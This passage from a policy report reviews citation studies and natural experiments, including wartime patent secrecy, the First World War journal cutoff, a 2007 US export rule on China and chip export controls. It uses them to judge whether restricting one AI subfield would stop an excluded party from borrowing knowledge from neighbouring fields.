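A government that tried to restrict neighbouring fields too would have to know which fields those will be in a few years. Kim and Magee followed 29 technologies, including batteries, 3D printing and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), through eight periods between 1976 and 2013. They defined each technology by its function and the knowledge behind it, so that each group of patents would match a technology engineers would recognise.

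The 29 technologies form 406 pairs. Kim and Magee call a link strong when the patents in a pair cite each other more than would be expected by chance. In any one period, 2 to 9 per cent of the pairs had a strong link. Over the full 38 years, 51 pairs had one at some point, and 57 pairs never cited each other.

Strong links tended to last. Of those in a given period, 68 per cent had also been strong in the period before. Kim and Magee also tested eight methods of forecasting the links. The best relied mainly on existing direct links. About four in five of its predictions of a strong link were right, but it missed about three in ten of the strong links that occurred.

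A shared link to a third technology was a poor predictor of whether two technologies would become linked themselves. In the late 1970s, cameras and LED lighting both had strong links to integrated circuits, but patents in the two fields did not cite each other in the next period. The fields had a strong link by 1989–93, so such connections can form, but nobody could have forecast this one from their shared link to integrated circuits.

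Kim and Magee conclude that knowledge flows increase mostly among technologies that already have links. This describes the total fairly well, but is less accurate for newly strong links. Of the 41 links that first became strong after the opening period, 21 grew from weak links and 20 came from pairs with no citations in the previous period. A list of today's strong links would cover about two-thirds of the strong links five years later, and many of the rest would be hard to predict.

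Even closely linked technologies borrow only a small part of their knowledge from each other. In 2009–13, MRI and computerised tomography, another kind of medical scanning, cited each other 13 times as often as expected by chance, but these citations made up little more than 1 per cent of all those the two technologies made. Across the 29 technologies studied, about 30 per cent of citations were to the same technology, 4 per cent were to one of the other 28, and 66 per cent were to technologies outside the study.

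This seems to conflict with the finding that twenty classes receive 80 per cent of citations. But Acemoglu and colleagues mapped the whole patent system, whereas Kim and Magee's sample covers about a tenth of American patents from those years, and a technology's main sources may well lie outside it. The broader map is therefore a better guide to how concentrated citations are. Kim and Magee's results are more useful for showing how the links change over time.

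### Spillovers that leave no citation

Citation maps show that fields grow together, but not that one makes the other grow. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It counts the patents that followed US Department of Energy grants to small firms, whether or not those patents cited the firms' work.

The department may well choose technologies that are about to advance quickly anyway, so simply comparing funded with unfunded technologies would exaggerate the effect of the money. Myers and Lanahan avoided this problem by using the fact that some states automatically add money to federal grants won by local firms. Two technologies can therefore receive the same federal funding but different totals, because the grant winners for one happen to be in more generous states. Differences in later patenting are then much more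 likely to come from the extra money than from the technology's promise.

The researchers also needed to connect grants to patents without relying on citations. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which reports on an earlier version of the study, describes how they compared the wording of each grant topic with the abstracts of patents in 10,378 narrow classes and graded the matches as strict, medium or loose. If a second company builds on a funded invention and patents the result in a matching class, its patent counts even if it cites nothing.

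In the published study, each patent by a grant recipient led to about three more by others. Sixty per cent of these spillovers occurred within the United States and the rest abroad. Many of the spillovers were in technologies substantially different from those the grants were meant to support.

The earlier version shows how much the result depends on what counts as a related technology. The National Academies give a cost of $2.31 million for each additional American patent that closely matched a grant's topic, and about $300,000 if loosely related patents also count. The $2.31 million figure has a wide margin of error, from $1.4 million to $6.3 million, and some of the loosely related patents may share little more than vocabulary with the grant.

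If benefits spread this widely, no government could list every field that gains from a given line of research. But only benefits that help someone rebuild a restricted capability would count as leakage, and the study did not measure those separately. Denying someone access to a technology is also not the reverse of giving that technology extra funding.

Citation data suggest that borders limit the spread of knowledge more than this. In *Determinants of Knowledge Flows and Their Effect on Innovation*, Peri used 4.5 million citations to trace knowledge between 147 regions from 1975 to 1996. He estimated that, on average, only 9 per cent of knowledge reaches people outside its country of origin. But knowledge about computers travelled substantially farther, as did knowledge from technological leaders. His average is probably too low for AI, because American AI research fits both descriptions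 and his data end before most researchers put their work online.

### How far to trust the measure

Patent examiners add many of the citations in a patent, sometimes to work the inventor has never seen. When Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty surveyed inventors in 2000, many had not known about the inventions their own patents cited. Kim and Magee still take the survey as support for using citations, which they consider a noisy but reasonably good indication of who learned from whom.

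Companies also cite strategically. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) notes that applicants may leave out relevant work, or disclose it only when that helps them profit from their own inventions or block a competitor's. The paper adds that citation habits differ between fields and that citation counts have risen over time, which makes comparisons between decades unreliable.

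Citations added by examiners are probably less of a problem for judging restrictions than for tracing past borrowing. An examiner who adds a citation has found relevant earlier work. The inventor may not have learned anything from it, but an outsider looking for a substitute could. A map that includes these citations may therefore overstate past borrowing but still be a decent guide to where someone could borrow next.

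Secrecy is harder to deal with. Patent citations don't capture trade secrets, classified weapons research or tacit knowledge. These gaps are likely to be largest in the technologies that governments most want to restrict. Much of AI is also missing, because researchers publish it in papers and public code without patenting it.

Comparing the words in patents is a useful check on citation data, because two inventions can use the same methods without either citing the other. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues analysed the abstracts of 6.5 million American patents from 1976 to 2021, grouped into 128 sectors. They found that links between sectors had a larger effect on innovation when measured by text than by citations. They suggest that citations mainly trace leading technologies, while shared wording also picks up small improvements. If so, citation maps understate how much an excluded party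 could borrow. However, shared wording doesn't prove borrowing, since two teams can describe similar work without either having learned from the other.

They also found that when links between sectors strengthen, the effect on innovation takes more than five years to appear and then lasts. If cutting links works the same way in reverse, a restriction could look harmless for several years before it had much effect.

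None of these methods can show whether a source was indispensable, because citations record what inventors used when every source was available, not what they would have done without one. A citation share can indicate how much of a field's knowledge comes from one source, but that source may be easy to replace even if hundreds of patents cite it, or irreplaceable even if only three do.

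## What citations show about borrowing between AI subfields

Patents miss much of AI, so citations between conference papers give a closer view of what its subfields borrow from one another. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted these citations for 106,622 full-length papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. They sorted the papers by conference into five subfields: general AI, computer vision (the analysis of images and video), machine learning (general methods for learning from data), natural language processing, and web and information retrieval (which includes search engines and recommendation systems).

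### How much the subfields cite one another

Li and colleagues used the observed-to-expected citation ratio, which Kim and Magee had applied to patents. Suppose the papers in a collection make one million citations, of which field A makes 10 per cent and field B receives 20 per cent. If authors ignored field boundaries, 20,000 of field A's 100,000 citations would go to field B. If the actual number is 22,000, the ratio is 1.1, meaning that field A cites field B 10 per cent more than would be expected by chance.

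| Citing subfield | Cited subfield | Ratio, 2000–2024 | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Vision | 5.3 | rose from 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Language | Language | 4.6 | fell |
| Web and retrieval | Web and retrieval | 4.4 | fell |
| Vision | Machine learning | 1.1 | rose from 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Language | Machine learning | not above chance | rose from 0.6 to 1.1 |

Vision's citations of machine learning were the only ones between two different subfields that exceeded chance over the whole period. The borrowing runs mostly one way, since machine learning's ratio for citing each of the other subfields was 0.3 or less.

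Researchers in vision, language and web search build mainly on work in their own subfield. This favours restrictions, because an outsider without access to that work would lose their best source. But vision and language have both come to cite machine learning more than chance predicts, and restricting either of them would leave machine learning open to outsiders.

Real restrictions are much narrower than the subfields in this study, which weakens the case for them. The American rule on satellite-image software covers a small part of computer vision. Someone denied that software can still read and use the rest of vision research, including most of the work that Li and colleagues count as vision citing itself. The high ratio therefore suggests that this person has many closely related, freely available sources to draw on. It would support a restriction only if the restriction covered all of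 vision.

The shift towards machine learning is clearer in language research than in vision. Language research's citation ratio towards machine learning nearly doubled, while its ratio towards itself fell. Vision's ratio towards machine learning rose by about 60 per cent, but its ratio towards itself also rose by about 50 per cent, so the balance between the two hardly changed.

Li and colleagues suggest that vision depends on machine learning for its deep-learning algorithms, while machine learning draws on statistics and other basic disciplines. They present this as speculation, but they have some evidence for the link to statistics, which supplies about 30 per cent of the sources that machine learning takes from other disciplines. If they are right, vision draws indirectly on knowledge that no government could plausibly restrict.

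### Problems with the ratios

The paper describes the expected number of citations in two incompatible ways. Its text describes a random reshuffling that preserves how many citations each subfield makes and receives, as in the example of fields A and B. The printed formula uses numbers of papers:

expected citations from i to j = (papers in i ÷ all papers) × (papers in j ÷ all papers) × all citations

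The difference matters when some papers attract more citations than others. Suppose two fields each publish 20 per cent of the papers and make 20 per cent of the citations, but the second receives 40 per cent of all citations. If there are a million citations, the first field makes 200,000 of them, and 80,000 of those would go to the second field if authors ignored field boundaries. The printed formula gives an expected count of only 40,000, and therefore a ratio of 2, even though the two fields have no special connection.

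Li and colleagues probably used the printed formula. By the end of the period, general AI's ratio with itself was 0.4, and its ratios with the other subfields were generally between 0.2 and 0.6. If the expected numbers had come from shares of citations, a subfield's ratios would have to average 1, so they could not all be below 1.

This makes the 1.1 for vision and machine learning doubtful evidence of a special tie. If machine-learning papers attract just 10 per cent more citations than the average paper, that alone would explain the excess over chance. Li and colleagues found that the leading machine-learning papers are among the most cited in the whole field. But for an outsider looking for a substitute, the amount of borrowing matters more than whether it comes from a special tie or from machine learning's general popularity. Applied to the numbers of papers, the formula implies that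 vision papers cited machine learning about once for every six times they cited other vision papers.

Even that figure may be misleading, because Li and colleagues sorted papers by conference rather than by subject. One of the five most cited papers in their machine-learning group is Faster R-CNN, a method for finding objects in photographs, which most researchers would call vision. A vision paper that cites it is counted as borrowing from machine learning, so some of the apparent reliance on machine learning is vision researchers citing other vision research.

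The sample also has gaps. Li and colleagues found papers through their DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles, and some machine-learning conferences have published much of their work without DOIs. Missing papers reduce both the observed and the expected citations, so their effect on the ratios is unclear, but they would make the total amount of borrowing look smaller than it is. Incomplete records might also explain the study's finding that the share of machine-learning papers with an author from industry fell to 11 per cent in 2020–24, while it was rising in most of the other subfields. Li and colleagues propose that companies moved their research in-house, but papers with no recorded affiliation could produce the same fall.

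Finally, the study lists 7,280 papers from three large conferences on language and 23,025 from two on the web, and these counts appear to be swapped. A misprint in the table alone would not affect the results, but if the calculation also used the swapped counts, the self-citation ratios for language and web research are wrong by a factor of ten. The ratios for vision and machine learning don't depend on these two counts.

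### What language researchers cite

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that language research now cites itself less. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined 76,745 language papers and their 3.1 million citations to work in any field. The share of citations that went to other language papers rose from 5 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2000 and 40 per cent in 2020.

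Both findings can be right, because language research also grew. Suppose a field receives 5 per cent of all citations, and 20 per cent of the citations in its own papers go to work in the same field. The ratio is 4. If those figures later rise to 15 and 40 per cent, the within-field share has doubled but the ratio has fallen to 2.7. The share is usually the better guide to a restriction's effect, because it indicates how much an excluded party would have to replace. The ratio is better for spotting pairs of fields that are unusually close.

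Most of the other work that language researchers cite is also in computing. Computer science as a whole received 54 per cent of their citations in 1990 and 83 per cent in 2020. Over the full dataset, linguistics received 7.6 per cent, mathematics 2.8 per cent and psychology 2.6 per cent. Someone trying to rebuild a restricted language tool would therefore look mainly to other branches of computing, where papers and code are often public.

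Wahle and colleagues give less support to the idea that machine learning is becoming the common source. Machine learning's share of language researchers' citations to computer science rose from 3.9 to 10.1 per cent during the 1980s. Its share across the whole dataset, which recent papers dominate, is only slightly higher at 11.1 per cent. The rest of AI received 27 per cent, and information retrieval received about as much as machine learning.

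The two studies define machine learning differently, which may explain the difference in their results. Li and colleagues count every paper at a machine-learning conference, whatever its topic. Wahle and colleagues used software to label the cited computer-science papers by subject, based on their titles, abstracts and keywords. The software makes mistakes, but a subject label is closer to what a regulator needs to know. Wahle and colleagues' figures suggest that language research has relied on machine learning for decades, and part of the recent increase in Li and colleagues' data may reflect where researchers publish.

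In *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research*, Hazra, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1.2 million preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, posted up to 2017. They found that computer scientists tended to cite recent papers in their own field but older ones in the other two. If AI subfields borrow from one another in the same way, much of what researchers in one subfield need from another has been public for years, and a new restriction can't withdraw it. The evidence is indirect, because Hazra and colleagues compared whole disciplines and counted only references to other preprints on the same site.

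### From vision research to surveillance

Patent citations can show how AI research is used after publication. In a *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues used them to trace computer-vision research into surveillance technology. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they analysed more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, and found that most of the applications focused on detecting humans. The documents span four decades, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works.

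A simple keyword search would have missed much of this, because vision researchers use "object detection" for finding anything in an image, and the object is often a person. 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* reports that the researchers read and annotated 100 papers and patents by hand partly because of this jargon. In that random subset, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2025). The wider study's examples of surveillance technology include recognising faces, detecting people while they shop and analysing homes, streets and offices.

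Data about humans is a broad category that covers uses few would call surveillance, such as a car detecting pedestrians so it can brake. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, but vision research as a whole also grew, so their share may have risen much less.

Even so, the study shows that a sensitive application can be close to ordinary open research. A rule limited to research described as surveillance would miss much of the relevant work. Restricting object detection instead would affect a large part of computer vision, including the pedestrian detectors.

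The United States and China produced far more of the papers behind surveillance patents than any other country. If either tried to deny the other this capability by restricting access to its research, the other would still have its own. Smaller countries that do less research would be more exposed, although they too can read the published papers.

### When one borrowed method changes a field

Citation totals count a passing mention the same as a citation of a paper that changed how a whole subfield works. The transformer shows how this can mislead. Google researchers introduced this neural-network design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and tested it mainly on translation. A transformer lets each part of an input, such as a word in a sentence, draw directly on every other part. The parts don't have to be words, so researchers could apply the same design to patches of an image or a series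 of measurements.

Li and colleagues' lists of the five most cited papers in each subfield show how widely transformers spread. The paper that introduced them is the most cited in machine learning. Four of the five language papers build on transformers. So do at least two of the vision papers, one of which uses them to detect objects, and one of the general AI papers, which uses them to forecast time series. No paper on the web and retrieval list obviously builds on them. Thousands of other papers cite work from other subfields without having anything like this effect.

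Counting citations to the original paper would not reliably measure its influence either. Li and colleagues report 21,210 citations in their table, but in their discussion of limitations they give 6,466 from OpenAlex, the database they used, and 206,819 from Google Scholar. OpenAlex keeps different versions of a paper separate, which explains some of the gap. Later work can also use the design without citing the original paper, because researchers cite the model they adapted instead.

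The object-detection paper appeared in 2020, three years after the original transformer paper. Other vision researchers may have used transformers earlier, so three years is an upper estimate of how long the method took to spread to vision. Researchers presumably spent much of that time finding out whether it would work at all. Anyone who already knows that a transformer can analyse images can skip that stage.

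This transfer would have been hard to predict from citation patterns. When Wahle and colleagues divided language research into narrower topics, machine translation was the most inward-looking, with 66 per cent of its citations going to other translation papers. The exact figure is uncertain because they assigned papers to topics by common phrases in the titles. Translation research gave the rest of AI one of its most important methods, but an official who saw this figure would probably have judged translation one of the easier areas to restrict without affecting the rest of AI.

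If a government had restricted machine translation in 2016 but exempted published research, as American export law does, the transformer would have spread as it did. Forbidding publication might have delayed the transformer's use in foreign translation systems, but it would also have kept the method from domestic researchers in vision, forecasting and every other area that later adopted it. Officials could not have foreseen that harm from 2016 citation data, because the transformer did not yet exist.

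Some important transfers leave almost no citations. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, point out that many of the central ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them at scale until the 2010s. Graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games, helped make that possible. Citations between AI papers would barely show this contribution from the games industry.

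Researchers who change subjects also carry methods with them. Li and colleagues followed the most productive authors in each subfield and found that most of the largest moves between research topics led into general AI. There were 241 more moves from vision to general AI than in the opposite direction. The topic labels come from an automatic classification of papers, so a change of label may not mean much change in a person's work. Researchers who do change topics bring tacit knowledge that reference lists don't record.

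New methods now spread quickly too. Among the most cited fifth of vision papers, the average time to collect 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 400 between 2010 and 2019. Li and colleagues suspect that vision's standard benchmark datasets caused this by letting other researchers reproduce results quickly. The newest papers are counted only if they reached 100 citations quickly, which exaggerates how fast recent work spreads, but this bias should be smaller for papers from the 2010s. If a government starts drafting a rule when an important paper appears, researchers in several countries may have built on the paper before the rule takes effect.

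The spread of deep learning has probably made borrowing easier. Klinger and colleagues describe how deep learning came to dominate vision, speech, translation, robotics and game playing, and find that the diversity of topics in AI research has stagnated. An engineer who has trained networks for one of these tasks already has many of the skills needed for another. A single model can also learn several of these tasks at once, and this need not produce any citations between the subfields.

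Klinger and colleagues stress that deep learning needs large datasets and a great deal of computing power, so AI research that relies on deep learning depends on both. An excluded party can take its methods from almost any subfield, but it still has to find processors to run them and data on the restricted task.

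## Studies that compare restricted knowledge with similar unrestricted knowledge

Citations can't show how people manage without a source, so economists study cases where a government or a war cut off access to some knowledge or goods but not to similar ones. None of the cases below is about AI software, but they come closer than citation counts to showing how a restriction affects the people it shuts out and whether anyone else makes up for the loss.

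### How the comparison works

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted group with the change over the same period in a similar unrestricted group. Suppose a government restricts one field of technology and leaves a similar field open. These are invented figures for the number of patents per year in each field.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
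| Restricted field | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Open field | 80 | 110 | +30 |

The restricted field's annual patent count rose from 100 to 110, which on its own doesn't show whether the restriction had an effect. The open field's annual count rose by 30 over the same years. If the restricted field would also have gained 30 without the restriction, it would now produce 130 patents a year, so the restriction has reduced its output by 20 a year.

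This estimate assumes that both fields would have gained the same number of patents without the restriction, which nobody can test directly. Researchers can check whether patenting in the two fields followed similar trends before the restriction. Similar trends would support the assumption but not prove it, because officials don't choose what to restrict at random.

Comparisons between neighbouring fields can also mislead because inventors move between them. Suppose the restricted field gained 10 patents and the open field gained 30, but 10 of those 30 came from inventors who had left the restricted field. Without the restriction, each field would have gained 20. The restricted field therefore lost 10 patents, rather than the 20 implied by the comparison, and total invention did not fall. If the open field depends on the restricted one, both will slow down, and the comparison will understate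 the restriction's effect. The best comparison group therefore resembles the restricted field but has little to do with it, and such a group is hard to find in AI.

### Inventions that the US Patent Office kept secret

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. The office suspended applications under these orders, and from 1941 an inventor who disclosed the invention could go to prison for up to two years. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. At the height of the war, the orders covered more than half of all applications in the most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

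Nearly all the programme's remaining secrecy orders lapsed together on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later invention. He tested whether the gap between secret and ordinary patents was different for inventions filed early in the war and those filed late. Comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would have been misleading because officials had picked out the important inventions, and secret patents eventually collected more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

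Among inventors without a government research contract, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer, after allowing for the gap between them. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself was responsible. Secrecy seemed to affect whether a patent received its first one or two citations, but Gross found no effect on whether it became heavily cited. Perhaps inventors built on the most important inventions however long these had been secret. Inventors filing three or four years later were less likely to build on the patents that had been secret for longer, but the difference faded after that.

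Government contractors' patents showed no detectable loss. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers, so work on it could continue among those approved. A developer that releases a model only to selected users hopes for something similar.

The orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents, then tracked them in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, stems from secret patents were no more common than stems from open ones. Their use then jumped and stayed higher for at least ten years. If the ideas had been circulating earlier, the words should have appeared earlier too, although someone who independently invented the same thing might have called it something else.

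Commercial use seems to have stopped as well. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in Du Pont's product catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949. This evidence comes from only one company, but Du Pont had more secrecy orders than any other American chemical manufacturer.

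The firms under the orders mostly did not fill the gap. The larger the share of a firm's applications in a field that the patent office had made secret, the less likely the firm was to patent in that field after the war, until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without a government contract reacted most. American patents can't show whether Germany or Japan already had the same inventions. Officials could cancel an order if they learned that the enemy had comparable technology. They rarely did so before 1945, but this is weak evidence that the enemy lacked the technology, since a document from that year describes a "natural tendency" to be cautious.

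The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued these powers in peacetime. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied its effects using patents filed between 1982 and 2000. They wanted to compare secrecy with full disclosure, rather than long secrecy with short secrecy. A secret patent can't be cited, so they looked instead at the older patents that each secret invention had built on.

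For example, suppose a secret radar invention built on an earlier antenna patent. Had the radar invention been public, other inventors would have improved on it, and some of them would also have cited the antenna patent. If secrecy prevents those improvements, the antenna patent should receive fewer citations than a similar patent whose successor stayed public. De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared 505 such older patents with 1,244 others from the same technology classes and years. The matched patents had received the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. Requiring equal citations beforehand serves a similar purpose to difference-in-differences, although the method is matching.

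While the orders were in force, the older patents that secret inventions built on received about 1.35 fewer citations than the comparison patents. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe this as a fall of around 40 per cent, measured against the average for both groups. Against the comparison group alone, it is about 36 per cent. A different statistical model gives 29 per cent, and using patents with similar wording instead of citations gives about 24 per cent. The shortfall in citations had not closed five years after the secrecy ended. These figures are for orders that lasted at least three years. Orders of less than a year had no detectable effect, as one would expect, because the office published applications only when it granted them, typically about two years after filing.

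This study has the most direct evidence on neighbouring fields. Citations to the older patents from technology classes that never received a secrecy order fell by about 38 per cent, almost as much as the 42 per cent fall in classes that did. The neighbouring fields therefore slowed down too, since inventors working around a secret invention should have cited those patents at least as often as before. Firms with no defence contracts lost about 72 per cent of their citations, compared with 27 per cent for defence contractors, possibly because contractors had other ways to hear about the work. Inventors within 500 kilometres of the older patent's owner showed no clear loss, while those farther away did. De Rassenfosse and colleagues take this to mean that people nearby learn from one another without needing the patent.

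However, the study leaves out foreign citations. Secrecy orders are meant to keep inventions from foreign powers, but the study measures losses among American inventors, who were not the target. Foreign inventors may have made up for these losses, or they may have lost just as much.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The First World War shut scientists out of foreign knowledge on a much larger scale, dividing Germany and the other Central Powers from Britain, France and later the United States. Harvard librarians stamped each journal on arrival, so historians can see how long delivery took. One leading German chemistry journal took 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until the boycott formally ended in 1926.

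Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of scientists' citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85 per cent relative to the share going to research from their own country. The scientists apparently did not know about the new enemy papers. Hostility does not explain the fall, because they went on citing enemy papers from before the war.

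Iaria and colleagues tested whether this ignorance mattered by comparing scientists who had relied on the best enemy research with scientists who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemistry depended heavily on Germany, with 32 per cent of its prewar citations to leading research going to the enemy camp, while American biology relied mostly on American work. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30 per cent fewer papers a year in top journals relative to the biologists. Across all fields, scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The results hold when the comparison is limited to scientists in the same field and camp, such as Allied chemists, and when it excludes chemists, who were the most involved in making weapons.

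These scientists still had the research of their own country and its allies. Scientists in neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden kept citing foreign work as before, so they could in principle have passed on what they read. Output fell anyway, so these sources can have replaced only part of the missing research. The very best research was apparently much harder to replace than good research, since scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

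The most productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest, though they also had more papers to lose. This does not necessarily contradict Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that withheld knowledge matters most to people of middling skill because the best can rediscover it. The two claims are about different tasks. A top scientist without foreign journals may make fewer original discoveries and still be able to reproduce a capability that is known to exist.

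The two camps' research also diverged. Their paper titles became less similar after 1914 and did not return to their earlier similarity until 1930. If something similar happened in AI, an excluded country might end up with methods that its rivals no longer understood well, much as American chip firms lost track of Chinese chipmaking when they withdrew their engineers.

The war is a poor model for a subfield restriction in one respect, because it cut scientists off from all recent enemy research at once. American biochemists who lost access to German biochemistry also lost access to German chemistry and medicine. A restriction on one subfield leaves foreign research in neighbouring subfields available, so the excluded party should find it easier to cope.

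### The 2007 rule on exports to China

The most relevant test of an export control comes from an American rule of June 2007. It required a licence for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. A draft from the previous year covered 77 groups of products, but officials dropped 18 of them after public comments and a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported restricted goods before 2007 with others that had imported dropped goods but no restricted ones, following both groups over time.

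The table shows how the affected firms changed relative to the comparison firms up to 2013. The last row is about Chinese firms that made similar goods and sold them to the affected importers.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Imports of restricted goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of restricted goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications related to restricted goods | +65.1% |
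| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Suppliers' patent applications related to restricted goods | +361% |

The rule clearly restricted supply. Many American firms could not tell which customers had military ties, so they avoided risky sales. Suppliers in other countries did not replace the lost sales, perhaps because officials had considered foreign availability when deciding which products to drop from the list, so the goods that remained were probably harder than average to buy elsewhere.

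The affected firms responded by doing more research. Liu and colleagues conclude that export controls can speed up the innovation they are meant to suppress. They found no sign that the two groups' research spending or patenting was diverging before 2007. The number of applications that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose, so the increase in patenting did not consist only of worthless applications.

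The statistical transformation used to calculate these percentages can give misleading results when many firms have no patents or research spending. The changes in simple shares were more modest. Relative to the comparison firms, the share of firms with any research spending rose by 3.6 percentage points and the share with any patent application rose by 2.8 points. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the rise in patenting remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method gave results in the same direction, but its sample was much smaller and several of the results could have been due to chance.

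A deeper worry is that officials looked first at military usefulness when deciding which products to drop, so the 18 they dropped were not a random selection. If the Chinese government started to promote militarily useful technologies at around the same time, patenting in those areas would have increased even without an American rule. Private companies, rather than state-owned ones, account for most of the increase, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

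Liu and colleagues interpret the rise in other patents as adaptation, with firms changing their products and processes as well as replacing the missing parts. If so, neighbouring knowledge filled the gap. But a general rise in patenting could also mean that the affected firms were becoming more inventive than the comparison firms for some other reason.

The suppliers' patents fit the idea of substitution better, because only those related to the restricted goods increased clearly. But the 361 per cent increase is from a tiny base. Suppliers went from roughly 0.02 applications each per year to about 0.07 more than that. The invoices that identify the suppliers also begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. A firm that developed a substitute in 2009 and won customers with it would appear in the data as a supplier, but a firm that tried and failed might not. This could exaggerate the response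 considerably.

Patents don't show whether the firms recovered what they had lost. Their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison firms, so the rule did hurt them. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting technical progress, and nobody can quantify the leakage without knowing that.

### Controls on advanced chips

The American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are different because every subfield of AI needs processors, so developers can't get around them by borrowing from a neighbouring field. The controls can still lose some of their effect if other countries sell the same goods, if the excluded country learns to make them, or if its developers find ways to use less computing power.

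Sales by other countries have been substantial, at least for equipment. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined monthly trade in 32 groups of chip-related products from January 2017 to August 2024. It covered four rounds of American controls, issued in 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, and used difference-in-differences to compare trade that the controls affected with trade they did not.

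American chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent. American equipment exports showed no clear change, but equipment exports from the other producers in the study rose by 66 per cent on average, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan, while Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell. The rise in equipment exports took about eight months to appear and then persisted. The other producers' chip exports rose at first but then fell below the level expected without the controls, so these producers did not replace American chips in the same way.

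This looks like leakage through foreign suppliers, but some of it may not be. The American controls targeted advanced chips and left out older designs, which cars and household electronics use in huge numbers. Buying machines to make those older chips doesn't weaken the controls, but broad trade categories don't separate these machines from ones for making advanced chips. Chinese firms may also have bought machines early because they expected tighter rules, which Bonnet and colleagues think is likely. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on some equipment in 2023, and a machine bought in time to avoid a control still weakens that control.

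Foreign suppliers don't always replace American ones. According to Bonnet and colleagues, Ando and others found that Japanese exports of high-end chips to China fell significantly after the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its list of restricted firms. Crosignani and others found that American suppliers tended to cut ties with Chinese customers that came under controls, and that the Chinese firms then reorganised their supply chains. The American suppliers lost profits and jobs.

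Bonnet and colleagues found that China's chipmaking capacity had, if anything, expanded during the controls. They think industrial policy that Beijing had planned long before the controls probably helped. This evidence is harder to interpret because their figures don't show how much of the new capacity can make the advanced chips that AI developers want.

Liu and colleagues quote officials and critics who disagree about the effects of the American controls. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, played down an advanced chip in a new Huawei phone, saying that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that the controls were working. Dan Wang, an analyst of Chinese technology, concluded in 2025 that American restrictions had, on balance, "accelerated China's innovation drive". René Haas, head of the British chip designer Arm, warned that controls could force rival ecosystems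 to develop.

China can be both years behind and catching up faster than before, because Raimondo was talking about the size of the gap and Wang about the effort to close it. Neither claim shows what the controls achieved. Measuring that would require comparing China with a similar country that faced no controls, and no such country exists. Nor can anyone compare AI subfields that need advanced chips with similar subfields that don't, the way trade economists compare restricted products with unrestricted ones.

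The steady improvement of Chinese AI models, which Triolo cites against the controls, is not conclusive evidence either. A developer can train a good model on chips it bought before a rule took effect, on weaker chips that the rule allows, or with methods that need less computing. A company that doesn't have enough chips to both train its best model and serve its customers may also put training first and ration the service. The gap between the best Chinese and American models would then understate the controls' effect. On the other hand, if better methods can keep making up for missing chips, the controls will do less than their supporters hope, however scarce chips become.

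### What carries over to AI

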